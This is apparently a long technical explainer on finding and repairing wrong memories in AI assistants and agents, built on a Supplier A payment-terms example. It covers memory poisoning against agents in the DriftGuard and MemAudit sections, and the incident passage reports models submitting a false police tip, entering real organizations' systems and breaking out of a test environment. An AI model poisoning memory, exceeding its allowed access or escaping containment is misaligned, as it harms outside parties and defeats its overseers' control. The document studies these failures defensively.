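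Claude's users can back up its memory themselves, because Anthropic includes it in data exports. Importing a backup might not restore the same memory, because the import feature is experimental and Anthropic has described it as extracting key information from the imported text. Resetting memory permanently deletes everything in it.

An export also helps when the company redesigns the product. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's current memory, it told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something that they could export their old memory until 9 September 2026. Users who first noticed a missing fact after that date could no longer export the old memory.

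In announcing Copilot memory, Microsoft promised that users could view, edit or delete memories, but its guides explain only how to delete them.

As a workaround, users can delete the wrong memory and tell Copilot the right fact. Microsoft says Copilot also merges related memories and updates outdated ones. The text a user checked in March may therefore read differently in August, with no older wording to compare it with.

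All four assistants let users turn memory off, but this doesn't necessarily delete anything. ChatGPT keeps past chats when memory is off and may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. In Claude, a company can turn memory off for all its employees, who then can't view or delete their entries. If the company turns memory back on, Claude can use those entries again.

### Can a user find the original conversation?

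In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* described memories as not linked to specific conversations. ChatGPT can now show sources under a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email. If the assistant proposed paying Supplier A on day 60, the head of purchasing might be able to open the source email under the reply and see the words "for this order".

The link goes from a reply to its sources, so a user can trace a wrong memory only after getting a reply that relies on it. OpenAI doesn't describe a link from each item in the memory list to the conversation behind it, and it warns that the sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. Similarly, Claude gives citations when it searches old chats, but Anthropic doesn't describe any for stored topics.

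Gemini's label for replies that used saved information is weaker evidence because it sometimes appears by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Subscribers with Google's Personal Intelligence feature can also quickly check whether memory made a difference by using a button that regenerates a reply without personalization. If the payment date changes from day 60 to day 30, something in memory is probably responsible.

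The conversation a memory came from can also be deleted before anyone needs to check it. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but keeps a user's saved instructions until the user deletes them.

### Editing the list may not be enough

Claude comes closest to showing users everything, because Anthropic lists all stored topics on one page. But on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, and correcting a topic doesn't change those chats. A later search could still find the conversation that mentions 60 days.

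ChatGPT's summary is less complete. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps.

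Microsoft 365 Copilot separates saved memories from inferred ones most sharply. Users can see and delete saved memories. Copilot also infers details from their chat history, and Microsoft stores both kinds in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. To remove an inferred detail, users can delete every chat that contains it. Otherwise, Microsoft (2026) tells them to turn off chat-history personalization, which deletes all the inferences, or to contact their IT administrator. If they turn personalization back on within 30 days, the deleted inferences return.

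An administrator can search for and delete both saved and inferred memories. However, Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, doesn't log memory actions, so the company couldn't use its audit log to find out when "60 days" appeared. Anthropic doesn't log individual employees' memory edits either.

If Gemini learned something from an email in a connected app, Google tells users to remove it by deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the information again in the email or in a chat.

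Deleting a chat can make a memory error harder to investigate without correcting it, because the user loses the evidence while the saved memory stays. Claude's older memory removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours, so someone used to that system could easily assume the current one does the same. It is safer to read the original chat and correct the memory before deciding whether to delete the chat.

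### When memory is a folder of files

Coding agents often keep their memory in text files, which users can open in any editor. Claude Code's notes work this way. If the folder is under Git, as it is with Letta's MemFS, a user can also see exactly what the agent changed. The diff for 3 March might look like this:

```diff
- Supplier A's terms are 30 days.
+ Supplier A's terms are 60 days.
```

The minus sign marks the removed line and the plus sign marks its replacement. Someone who finds the wrong line in August can use Git to see which commit last changed it, when, and under whose name, without reading six months of diffs. They can then revert the commit. If the agent has edited the same line since, Git may report a conflict, which the user resolves by choosing the right text.

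This is much better than most consumer controls, but an ordinary folder keeps no history, so somebody has to set up Git and make sure the agent's changes get committed. If one commit contains a whole day's notes, reverting it removes the good ones too. Git also has no record of the email unless the agent mentions it in the file or the commit message.

### Review before saving

The best time to catch the Supplier A error was 3 March, before the agent had used the entry. Munirathinam's memorywire lets a person review a change before it takes effect. For a new entry that requires approval, the process is as follows:

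1. The agent proposes the entry. Memorywire stores it with a special value, −1, in the field that normally holds a deletion time.
2. Searches return only entries where that field is empty, so the agent can't retrieve the pending one.
3. The reviewer sees the proposed change as a diff against the current memory, along with the agent's request and, optionally, its reasoning.
4. If the reviewer approves, memorywire clears the field and the entry becomes active. The reviewer can also reject the entry, merge it with an existing one, or remove an old entry that it replaces.
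5. Memorywire logs the decision, with the reviewer's identity and the time.

Deletions and merges can go through the same process, but by default the command that expires old entries doesn't.

Approval is off by default. The program that writes an entry can request it, or an operator can set a rule that triggers it. Munirathinam plans to make it easier to require approval by source, type or content. That would suit the purchasing agent, which could send payment terms, bank details and procedures to a person for approval and save routine delivery notes automatically.

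Some consumer assistants have a lighter version of this. Microsoft says Copilot asks before saving information that seems important, but elsewhere says it saves automatically. If a user lets Claude remember sensitive topics, such as health, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about them, so the user can review the entry only after it is stored.

### What does review cost?

Suppose a person reviews all 20 of the purchasing agent's daily entries and spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 10 minutes a day, or 30 hours over 180 days. If two entries a week are wrong, the reviewer sees one error in every 70 entries, and could easily start approving entries without reading them closely.

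A reviewer who stopped only half of these errors at the start would still cut the average number of undiscovered errors from about 26 to about 13, if the mean detection delay for the rest stayed at 90 days.

Memorywire has an optional feature that reduces the work. It tracks which patterns a reviewer always approves or rejects, and after a set number of consistent decisions it starts allowing the approved patterns automatically. It still logs each automatic decision. The difficulty is that a short run of good entries says little about a rare error. If each entry independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that n entries in a row are all correct is

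(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/70 and n = 20, there is about a 75% chance that the software would stop asking before the reviewer had seen a single mistake. The reviewer would need to see about 210 entries to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, and would also have to recognize it. If the reviewer misses plausible errors, the software learns to approve them.

Automatic approval is therefore more suitable for entries that do little damage when wrong. A company could also have a person keep reviewing a random sample of automatically approved entries to check whether the pattern still deserves approval.

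Review also delays correct updates. If someone clears the queue once a day and entries arrive evenly around the clock, entries wait 12 hours on average, and the agent works from the old memory in the meantime. This would have been harmless for Supplier A, since the old memory was right. But if a supplier had closed its bank account, the agent might send a payment to the closed account while the new details waited for approval. It would be safer to hold payments to that supplier until someone had reviewed the change.

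### Do people notice wrong memories?

Researchers were designing such controls before most assistants had long-term memory. Huang and colleagues' *Memory Sandbox* (2023) treated an assistant's memories as objects that users could view, edit, summarize and share between conversations. It was a design probe to explore how people might manage memory, and it doesn't establish how many errors they would catch.

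Munirathinam plans to test memorywire's review screen with 10 to 20 people who operate agents, but hadn't run the study when the paper appeared. The study would mainly measure whether reviewing diffs takes less time than the alternative, which Munirathinam describes as "approve everything blindly". That seems the wrong measure, because blind approval takes almost no time and catches no errors. It would be more useful to plant known errors among the entries and measure how many the reviewers find, how long they take and how many good entries they reject.

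The four companies' guides give no figures for how many users open their memory page or correct anything there. Many users may have no reason to look, because ChatGPT creates nearly all its saved memories without an explicit request. Users can edit memories, but without data on how often they do, we can't assume that this shortens the detection delay by much.

### What would someone have to notice about Supplier A?

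Users are probably best at checking facts about themselves. Someone who eats meat will see at once that "the user is vegetarian" is wrong. But the head of purchasing may deal with dozens of suppliers and not know all their terms by heart, and 60 days is an ordinary period. The entry's only fault is a missing phrase, and it has no spelling mistake, contradiction or odd wording that would reveal the omission.

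What the user could notice depends on what the screen shows:

| What the user sees | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|
| "Supplier A's terms are 60 days" | Only their own knowledge of the terms |
| A change from 30 days to 60 days | The payment period has doubled without a new contract |
| The change and "You may take 60 days to pay for this order." | The words "for this order" |

A consumer memory list usually shows the user only the first row. Memorywire's diff would show the second if it matched the new entry with the old one. The sentence from the email makes the mistake much easier to see, but memorywire's source field might be empty or hold only the email's ID. The agent's reasoning wouldn't help much, because an agent that had misread the email would probably say that Supplier A had extended its terms.

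A good review screen would show the old value, the new value and the quoted sentence side by side, with a question about whether the change applies to every order or only one. That question directs the reviewer to the detail most likely to be missing. A reviewer who notices it should write a full correction: "Supplier A's standing terms are 30 days; it allowed 60 days for one order in March." If they just changed 60 back to 30, the agent might reread the email and make the same mistake.

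## How are a wrong memory and a safe restore point found?

Most experiments on rollback begin after someone has noticed a fault. MemTxn needs an outside signal before it restores anything, and ChronoMem rolls back only when a user asks. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts its audit from harmful behavior that someone has observed.

In practice, someone has to notice that the agent is behaving badly, find the memory entry that caused it, and choose a version to restore. A company can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

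### How long do faults go unnoticed?

Companies seem to publish very little about how long memory errors go undetected. The nearest evidence comes from the following cases, in which agents did something wrong on other people's systems, though none was a memory error.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was in a test where it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them in October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating first.

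The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That may partly explain the delay, since nobody has a reason to look for an action that has no visible effect.

Other delays were longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. The review found all three incidents by its second day. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

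That review missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases of similar severity.

In August, Anthropic could find an incident from January because it still had the transcripts. The purchasing agent's company could do the same only if it had kept its session records and old versions of the agent's memory.

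### Looking for errors before anyone complains

Regular audits put a rough limit on the delay. Suppose a company checks its whole store every A days, errors arrive evenly over time, and each check has an independent chance c of catching a given error. The mean detection delay is

A × (1/c − 1/2).

If a perfect check runs every 30 days, a wrong memory goes undetected for 15 days on average. If each check catches only half of the errors, the average rises to 45 days. The real delay would probably be longer, because a reviewer who finds "Supplier A's terms are 60 days" plausible in April will probably find it plausible in May.

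Checking a sample takes less work, but it is unlikely to find a particular mistake. A random sample of 100 of the agent's 3,600 entries has about an 11% chance of including any of the four wrong ones about Supplier A. Sampling is more useful for estimating the overall error rate. If the agent writes two wrong entries a week, the sample should contain one or two of them. To catch expensive errors, the company would do better to check every payment term and bank account against the signed contracts.

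It could also keep a list of questions with known answers, such as "How many days does Supplier A allow for payment?", and ask a copy of the agent every week. This would have revealed the change from 30 to 60 days within a week of the March email. Xiao and colleagues found that direct questions can expose an error that no longer shows up in ordinary answers.

The test has to run on a copy, or the agent may store the test questions as new memories. Someone also has to update the expected answers when a supplier really changes its terms. The list can reveal only errors in facts that its author thought to include.

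A contradiction check doesn't need such a list, because it compares entries with one another. It would have been most likely to catch the error on 3 March, when the new "60 days" could still be compared with the old "30 days". If the agent overwrote the old entry, a later check might find nothing wrong, since by August four entries contained the 60-day figure.

### Did memory cause the failure?

When an agent does something wrong, its memory may not be the cause. The model could have misread a sound item or made a mistake unrelated to memory. To find the cause, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares two runs of the same task, one with memory and one without. A judge looks for the first turn where the run with memory departs from the other in a way that leads to the failure. The judge can also conclude that memory had no causal role, or that the agent followed a sound item when another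 would have suited the task better, and in either case deleting the item would be the wrong repair.

If a memory caused the harm, reading the retrieved entries may not reveal which one. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One that looked suspicious was harmless, and the harm stopped only when the researchers neutralized a routine-looking memory that contained an attacker's payment address.

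Pan and colleagues also tested how well strong models could identify such memories from their text and the task so far. On the hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of retrieved memories misled the agent. Claude Opus 5, given worked examples, found 40% of these at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the results of replayed tasks found 55%. Even with that model, a reviewer would get about four false alarms for every misleading memory it caught.

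### How MemAudit ranks suspects

MemAudit combines replay with a search for entries that don't fit the rest of the store. It doesn't require anyone to identify the bad entries in advance.

1. **Collect the harmful events.** Each consists of a request, the harmful output and the entries that the agent retrieved.
2. **Remove one retrieved entry and replay the request.** The entry's causal score is h(original output) − h(new output), where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. An entry scores 1 if removing it stops the harm and 0 if removing it makes no difference.
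3. **Repeat for every retrieved entry and every event.** MemAudit adds up each entry's causal scores.
4. **Compare entries across the whole store.** One model measures how similar two entries are in meaning, and another estimates whether they contradict each other. An entry gets a high anomaly score if it contradicts entries on similar subjects.
5. **Combine the scores.** After putting both on a common scale, MemAudit calculates α × causal score + (1 − α) × anomaly score, with α = 0.6.
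6. **Remove the highest-ranked entries.** This happens only after all the replays, so that deleting one entry can't change the test of another.

The Supplier A error shows a weakness in step 2. Suppose the agent retrieved both the supplier profile and the payment procedure before scheduling a payment for day 60. If MemAudit removes either entry, the other still contains 60 days, so both would get a causal score of 0 even though together they caused the late payment. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this score may work less well when several entries support the same behavior.

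The anomaly score is supposed to help in such cases, but here it could easily flag a correct entry, because the four wrong entries agree with one another. If an old note about 30 days had survived, it would contradict all four and look like the anomaly.

### How well did MemAudit work?

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on a multiple-choice question task and on a shopping agent that attackers had steered toward a particular product. Bad entries made up 20% of the store in the question task and 15% in the shopping task. For comparison, the researchers deleted the same number of entries by three simpler rules: at random, by how often the agent retrieved them, and by how strongly they contradicted similar entries. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

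| Task and model | Before | Random | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
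| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.0% |

Deleting the most contradictory entries helped a little in some rows and made things worse in two, so a contradiction check doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Neither of MemAudit's two scores was enough by itself either. The attack still succeeded 28% to 48% of the time with only the causal score, and 32% to 50% of the time with only the anomaly score.

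The zeros depend heavily on the weight α. The attack succeeded in 24% to 36% of cases at a weight of 0.4, and it succeeded in 19% to 40% at 0.8. Tan and colleagues don't describe choosing the weight of 0.6 on separate data, and a company auditing its own store wouldn't know which weight to use. They also don't report how many sound entries MemAudit removed. The DeepSeek result is uncertain too, because another table in the paper gives 0% for what appears to be the same test.

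MemAudit stopped working when bad entries became common. In the question task, raising their share from 20% to 25% brought the attack's success rate back to 40–70%, and a 50% share brought it to at least 90%. In the shopping task, the attack failed completely when 15% of entries were bad but succeeded at least 80% of the time at 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that bad entries start to support one another, so removing one has little effect and none looks unusual. They suggest rollback or a cleanup of the whole store in such cases.

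Supplier A's four wrong entries are only about 0.1% of the writes since March, but they may be most of what the agent retrieves when it pays Supplier A. The experiments didn't test stores that are clean overall but mostly wrong about one subject.

MemAudit also needs the entries that the agent retrieved. If the system didn't log them, MemAudit repeats the search, as it did in the shopping task. This is reasonable if the store hasn't changed. But for a payment that the agent scheduled in June, a search of the August store could return entries that didn't exist in June. The company would also need the June version of the store, and a simulated payment system so that the replays don't make real payments.

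### Finding errors that nobody planted

The bad entries in MemAudit's tests came from an attack, and accidental errors may be harder to identify. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected 160 cases in which one of four memory systems gave a wrong answer without anyone planting an error. For each case, human annotators identified the earliest faulty operation that decided the outcome, such as an extraction that dropped a detail or a search that missed the right entry.

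The researchers added code to each system to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. Their tool follows these records forward from the messages most relevant to the question. If an operation looks correct, the tool moves on to whatever used the result. For Supplier A, it would start at the email, compare it with the extracted entry, and ideally stop there.

With GPT-5.4, this method identified the exact operation in 38% of cases. A version that searched the records by keyword found it in 46%, and giving the model the log as flat text worked in only 19%. Following the records did better than keyword search in Mem0, where more of the faults arose while the system was extracting or updating memories. Supplier A has this kind of fault. The two tools took about four minutes and one minute per case, so a company could reasonably try both.

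Newer models may do better, but the test made the task easier by giving the tool the correct answer to each question, which it used to find relevant messages. An investigator who knows only that some suppliers are complaining, and not that Supplier A's terms are 30 days, could not search this way. Deng and colleagues also concentrated on failures with a single decisive fault.

### Asking for a version in ordinary language

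After finding the wrong entry, a user still needs a restore point. In ChronoMem, they can describe the earlier state instead of giving a version number. The software searches short descriptions of what changed in each version, once by keyword and once by meaning. It merges the two ranked lists by giving each version 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in, where 60 is a common setting for this method. A version that ranks third in one list and tenth in the other gets about 0.030 points, while one that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other gets about 0.016. Another model then reorders the top candidates.

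Su and colleagues tested this selection separately from the restoration itself:

| Result | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| First choice was the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Right version was among the top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| First choice was within two versions of the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 39.4% instead of 33.4% for MemoryAgentBench, and 65.2% instead of 60.2% for the top five. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With either set of figures, the first choice was wrong more often than right. Merging the two searches without the final reordering did worse, choosing correctly in 12.0% and 24.3% of cases.

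Su and colleagues built the requests from the benchmarks' annotations, using templates such as "undo the update about [fact]", and had a model reword some. They left out dates and version numbers and discarded requests that didn't identify exactly one target. Real users would often be vaguer, though they could also mention a date, which should help a lot.

If the software restores the version just before the right one, the company loses one extra write, but if it restores the version just after, the wrong entry may still be there. Since ChronoMem deletes the versions later than the one it restores, it would be safer to show the user the top five candidates, with their dates and diffs, before changing anything.

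### Binary search over versions

The company can also test old versions until it finds where the fault began. Git's bisect command does this for software with a binary search. It starts with one version known to be good and a later one known to be bad, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats the search in the half that must contain the change that caused the fault.

At 20 writes a day, 180 days produce 3,600 versions. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 12 tests are enough (2¹² = 4,096). Suppose the wrong entry was the seventh write on 3 March. The first test uses version 1,800, from the evening of 31 May, and the agent answers "60 days". It gives the same answer with the versions from 16 April, 25 March and 14 March. Eight more tests narrow the search to the seventh write, and the version before it, the sixth, becomes the restore point. With only daily snapshots, eight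 tests would find the right day, and someone could then read that day's 20 writes.

Searching the write log is quicker than binary search when the wrong phrase is known, such as "60 days". Binary search is more useful when people can see the bad behavior but don't know which words caused it. But it finds when the behavior changed, which may be later than the original error. If payments became late only when the agent wrote its payment procedure in June, the search would end in June, and the version just before that would still contain the wrong March entry.

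Wang and Hong (2025), in *Time Travel*, state the condition that binary search relies on. Write P(v) = 0 if version v passes the test and P(v) = 1 if it fails. There must be some version k such that

P(vᵢ) = 0 for every i < k, and P(vᵢ) = 1 for every i ≥ k.

The test must be reliable, and there must be a single, lasting change from good to bad. Wang and Hong note that real software rarely meets this condition.

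#### Unreliable tests

One wrong result can send the search into the wrong half, and later tests won't correct the error. If each test is right 95% of the time, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Running every test three times and taking the majority result raises this to about 92%, but takes 36 tests instead of 12. Repeating tests helps only if the mistakes are random. If the model misreads the same note in the same way every time, all three results will be wrong.

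In Wang and Hong's system, a language model reads the changes at each step and labels the version good or bad. It got every step right in 23 of 31 searches, and a different model with extra training did so in 25. Looking up the stored value is more reliable than asking a model. If the company needs to test behavior, it should use the same model and instructions for every version. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of a model upgrade for a memory error.

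#### More than one change

Suppose a clerk corrected the Supplier A note on 10 April, but the agent copied "60 days" back from the supplier profile on 20 May. The 16 April version passes and the 31 May version fails, so the search between them ends at the 20 May change. Restoring the version just before that change would correct the note, but the profile would still be wrong and the agent could copy the error again.

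#### Where to start searching

If errors are usually noticed quickly, a search that starts in the middle of the history wastes tests. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that about half of the bugs came from the latest 0.69% of their project's history. A search that started nearer the recent end needed about 26% fewer tests on average. For the purchasing agent, 0.69% is 25 versions, or just over a day of writes.

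Memory errors may not follow this pattern. Bugs in new software surface soon because many people run it, while a note about one supplier can go unused for weeks. If the company suspects an error that was slow to surface, it should probably stick with testing the midpoint, which never takes more than 12 tests.

### What if the memory got worse gradually?

When a memory goes wrong through repeated small distortions, there may be no clear test for a bad version and no lasting change to find. With Zhang and colleagues' puzzle test, for example, a company could count any version that solved fewer than 90% of the puzzles as bad, but the restore point would then depend on the cutoff it chose.

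Near the pass mark, the result would also depend on luck. With 19 puzzles, the measured success rate of a version whose true rate is 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That version could easily solve 16 puzzles on one run and fail, then solve 18 on the next and pass. With 400 questions, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points, but each test would take far longer.

Testing a snapshot from each month on the same questions and comparing all the scores is more informative. A sudden drop would justify a binary search within that month. If the scores decline slowly instead, they would at least show which version worked best. Even that version may not be worth restoring. In Zhang and colleagues' longer test, GPT-5.5's best score with memory was only two points above its score without memory, and restoring that version would discard everything the agent had stored since.

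If the last good version has expired, even the oldest remaining version will fail the test, and the company will have to correct the entries in the current store one by one.

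## What happens to memories derived from a wrong one?

Correcting the entry of 3 March leaves the wrong figure in the three entries derived from it, and each of those needs a different repair:

| Derived entry | What it might contain | What a correction has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly summary | "Supplier A now allows 60 days", among notes on 29 other suppliers | Change one sentence and keep the rest |
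| Supplier profile | "Terms are 60 days, so use Supplier A when cash is short" | Change the figure and reconsider the advice |
| Payment procedure | "Schedule Supplier A's invoices for day 60" | Change the instruction before the next invoice arrives |

The profile may be the hardest to find. If a later rewrite keeps only "use Supplier A when cash is short", a search for "60 days" will miss it.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the harm with a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, the assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions it drew from them. The software later corrected the wrong facts. When it left the outdated conclusions in memory, the model answered 90.7% of 462 test questions correctly. Removing those conclusions raised the score to 99.6%.

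Late corrections did more harm, because the assistant had already drawn more conclusions from the wrong facts. The harm was also greater on MemoryAgentBench questions that require chaining several facts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.3% with an outdated intermediate answer in memory, compared with 92.1% when it stored no intermediate answers.

### How MemoRepair works

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, propose a full procedure for repairing derived entries. It starts once someone has identified the wrong entry:

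1. MemoRepair follows the lineage from the wrong entry and lists everything the agent derived from it, directly or through other entries.
2. It withdraws the wrong entry and everything on the list, so the agent can't retrieve any of them during the repair.
3. It chooses a repair method for each derived entry. It can rerun a stored calculation, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure, or retrain a skill stored in model weights. An entry with too little sound material behind it stays withdrawn.
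4. It decides which of the possible repairs are worth their cost.
5. It rebuilds the chosen entries in order, using the correction, unaffected material and entries it has already repaired. If the profile draws on the summary, the summary comes first.
6. It tests each replacement and returns it to use only if it passes. If one fails, everything that needs it stays withdrawn too.

Withdrawing the affected entries before the repair leaves the agent temporarily without a payment procedure for Supplier A, so a clerk might have to pay an invoice by hand. In the tests, skipping the withdrawal cut the repair time by about half but left every affected entry in use until the repair was over.

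The tests in step 6 need to cover content as well as format, because a new procedure that still schedules payments for day 60 would have a valid format. In the study, checking format alone wrongly passed 88.6% of bad replacements, and checking task behavior alone passed 29.8%.

### Which entries are worth rebuilding?

For step 4, MemoRepair gives each derived entry i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. Let xᵢ be 1 if it rebuilds the entry and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximizes

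Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. There are two constraints. Entries that it can't rebuild must have xᵢ = 0, and if entry i needs the repaired version of entry j, then xᵢ ≤ xⱼ. The second constraint prevents MemoRepair from rebuilding the payment procedure on top of a profile that is still wrong.

Suppose λ = 0.3, each repair costs 10, and the procedure needs the profile, which needs the summary. The values here are invented:

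| Entry | Value w | Net value w − 0.3 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 | −2 |
| Profile | 2 | −1 |
| Procedure | 8 | +5 |

The summary and profile aren't worth rebuilding on their own, but the procedure can't be rebuilt without them. Rebuilding all three has a net value of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, which is better than rebuilding none.

Zhao and colleagues show that a standard algorithm for *minimum cuts* can solve this problem exactly. A minimum cut is the cheapest way to separate two points in a network, called the source and the sink. For Supplier A, the network has these links:

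- from the source to the procedure, with capacity 5, because its net value is positive;
- from the summary to the sink with capacity 2, and from the profile to the sink with capacity 1, because their net values are negative;
- from the procedure to the profile and from the profile to the summary, with a capacity so large that no sensible cut would sever them.

A cut puts each entry on the source's side or the sink's side. Its cost is the total capacity of the links that lead from the source's side to the sink's. MemoRepair rebuilds the entries on the source's side:

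| Entries on the source's side | Cost of the cut | Net value of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Summary | 5 + 2 = 7 | −2 |
| Summary and profile | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | −3 |
| All three | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Procedure alone | Very large | Not allowed |

In every allowed row, the net value is 5 minus the loss from the cut, so the cut with the smallest loss is also the best repair. If the procedure's net value were only 2, leaving it out would lose 2 instead of 5. That would be the smallest loss, so all three entries would stay withdrawn.

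People can compare five rows by hand, but 40 entries have about a trillion possible selections, so choosing among them takes an algorithm. In the experiments, the minimum cut returned 1 to 5 percentage points more entries to use than a simpler rule that selected entries with the best value for cost.

The company could also make the problem easier by letting the agent rewrite the payment procedure directly from the corrected terms. The agent would then not have to update the summary and profile first.

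### How much did MemoRepair recover?

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two sets of agent records: ToolBench, in which agents use software tools, and MemoryArena, in which they work on long tasks across sessions. In each, they deleted source entries, corrected them, or changed a tool's interface so that old entries no longer applied. They compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM:

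| Benchmark and event | Affected entries still usable in the six systems | Repairable entries that MemoRepair returned to use | The same, attempting every repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 69.8–88.7% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| ToolBench, correction | 76.5–88.9% | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| ToolBench, interface change | 89.1–93.1% | 36.5% | 38.7% |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 73.9–89.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
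| MemoryArena, correction | 78.1–90.1% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| MemoryArena, interface change | 88.4–94.3% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

MemoRepair left no affected entry usable. This follows from its design, because the researchers gave it complete lineage and it withdrew everything the lineage reached. The six systems had no operation for withdrawing derived entries, so their high figures aren't surprising either.

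Rebuilding was harder. More than half of the repairable entries stayed withdrawn even after a correction, which supplies a sound replacement for the wrong source. Attempting every repair did only slightly better and cost 1.3 to 1.8 times as much, so saving money explains little of the shortfall. After a deletion in MemoryArena, many entries couldn't be rebuilt because they needed the deleted source.

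Two studies disagree on whether withdrawing an entry without rebuilding it is better than continuing to use it. Zhao and colleagues' task score improves after withdrawal, but the scoring almost guarantees this, because it penalizes an affected entry for having no replacement and adds half as much again if the old version is still visible. Chae and colleagues counted wrong answers and found that withdrawal alone raised errors per run from 0.53 to 0.71 with one model and from 0.47 to 0.65 with another. Rebuilding every derived entry reduced the errors to 0.02 and 0.00. Withdrawal alone is therefore a poor choice for most entries. A payment procedure may be an exception, because an agent without one could ask a person instead of following the wrong one and paying late.

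#### Missing links

MemoRepair's clean result depends heavily on complete lineage. Removing 1% of the lineage links at random left 17.7% of affected entries usable, and removing 5% left 61.8% usable. Those figures are close to what we'd expect if MemoRepair could reach each entry only through a chain of 19 recorded links, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is about 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is about 62%.

Extra links do much less damage. When Chae and colleagues added false links to complete lineage, the repair still reached every wrong entry, but it rebuilt between 13.5 and 18.1 entries per run, up from 10.0.

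### How far can one source reach?

Under the cautious "sound rule", everything the writer saw counts as a parent of what it wrote, so the rule misses few links but records many. Ameur and colleagues calculated how many entries a company would lose if it deleted every entry these links lead to.

Suppose an entry rests on f original sources, counting those behind any summaries that the writer read. If someone removes each source with probability p, independently of the others, each one survives with probability 1 − p. The entry survives only if all f do, so its chance is

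(1 − p)ᶠ.

If p = 1%, about 3.9% of entries with 4 sources would be removed, compared with 72.9% of entries with 130 sources.

Ameur and colleagues measured almost the same losses in ten long conversations totaling 5,953 turns. Removing 1% of the turns erased 3.8% of the memory entries when the agent wrote facts from four turns at a time without reading earlier memories. It erased 73.0% when the agent wrote from whole sessions and also read similar older memories.

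The second version's entries had an average of 181.5 sources, not 130. Using that average in the formula predicts a loss of 84%, which is too high because some entries had far fewer sources and were more likely to survive. When the researchers applied the formula to each entry's own number of sources, it predicted a loss of 77.2%.

A monthly summary that draws on all of the purchasing agent's roughly 600 entries for the month would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving the removal of 1% of them. If the agent wrote a separate summary for each of its thirty suppliers, with 20 sources each, any one summary would have an 82% chance of surviving.

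A single bad source can also affect many derived memories. In an earlier run with a smaller model and 967 derived entries, removing one turn erased 58 of them on average.

These figures measure how many entries were erased, not how many were wrong, so they are an upper limit on how many entries a wrong source could have made wrong through the recorded lineage. The true number may be much lower, because a summary can have Supplier A's email as a source without mentioning payment terms.

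*Recovery budgets for persistent AI-agent memory* (Ameur, Madani and Bouzefrane, 2026) is an earlier paper by the same group that directly addresses wrong sources. According to *Forget the Lineage*, it uses the same kind of dependency graph to put a limit on the work of repairing a store after someone finds that a source is wrong.

### Rebuilding from what is left

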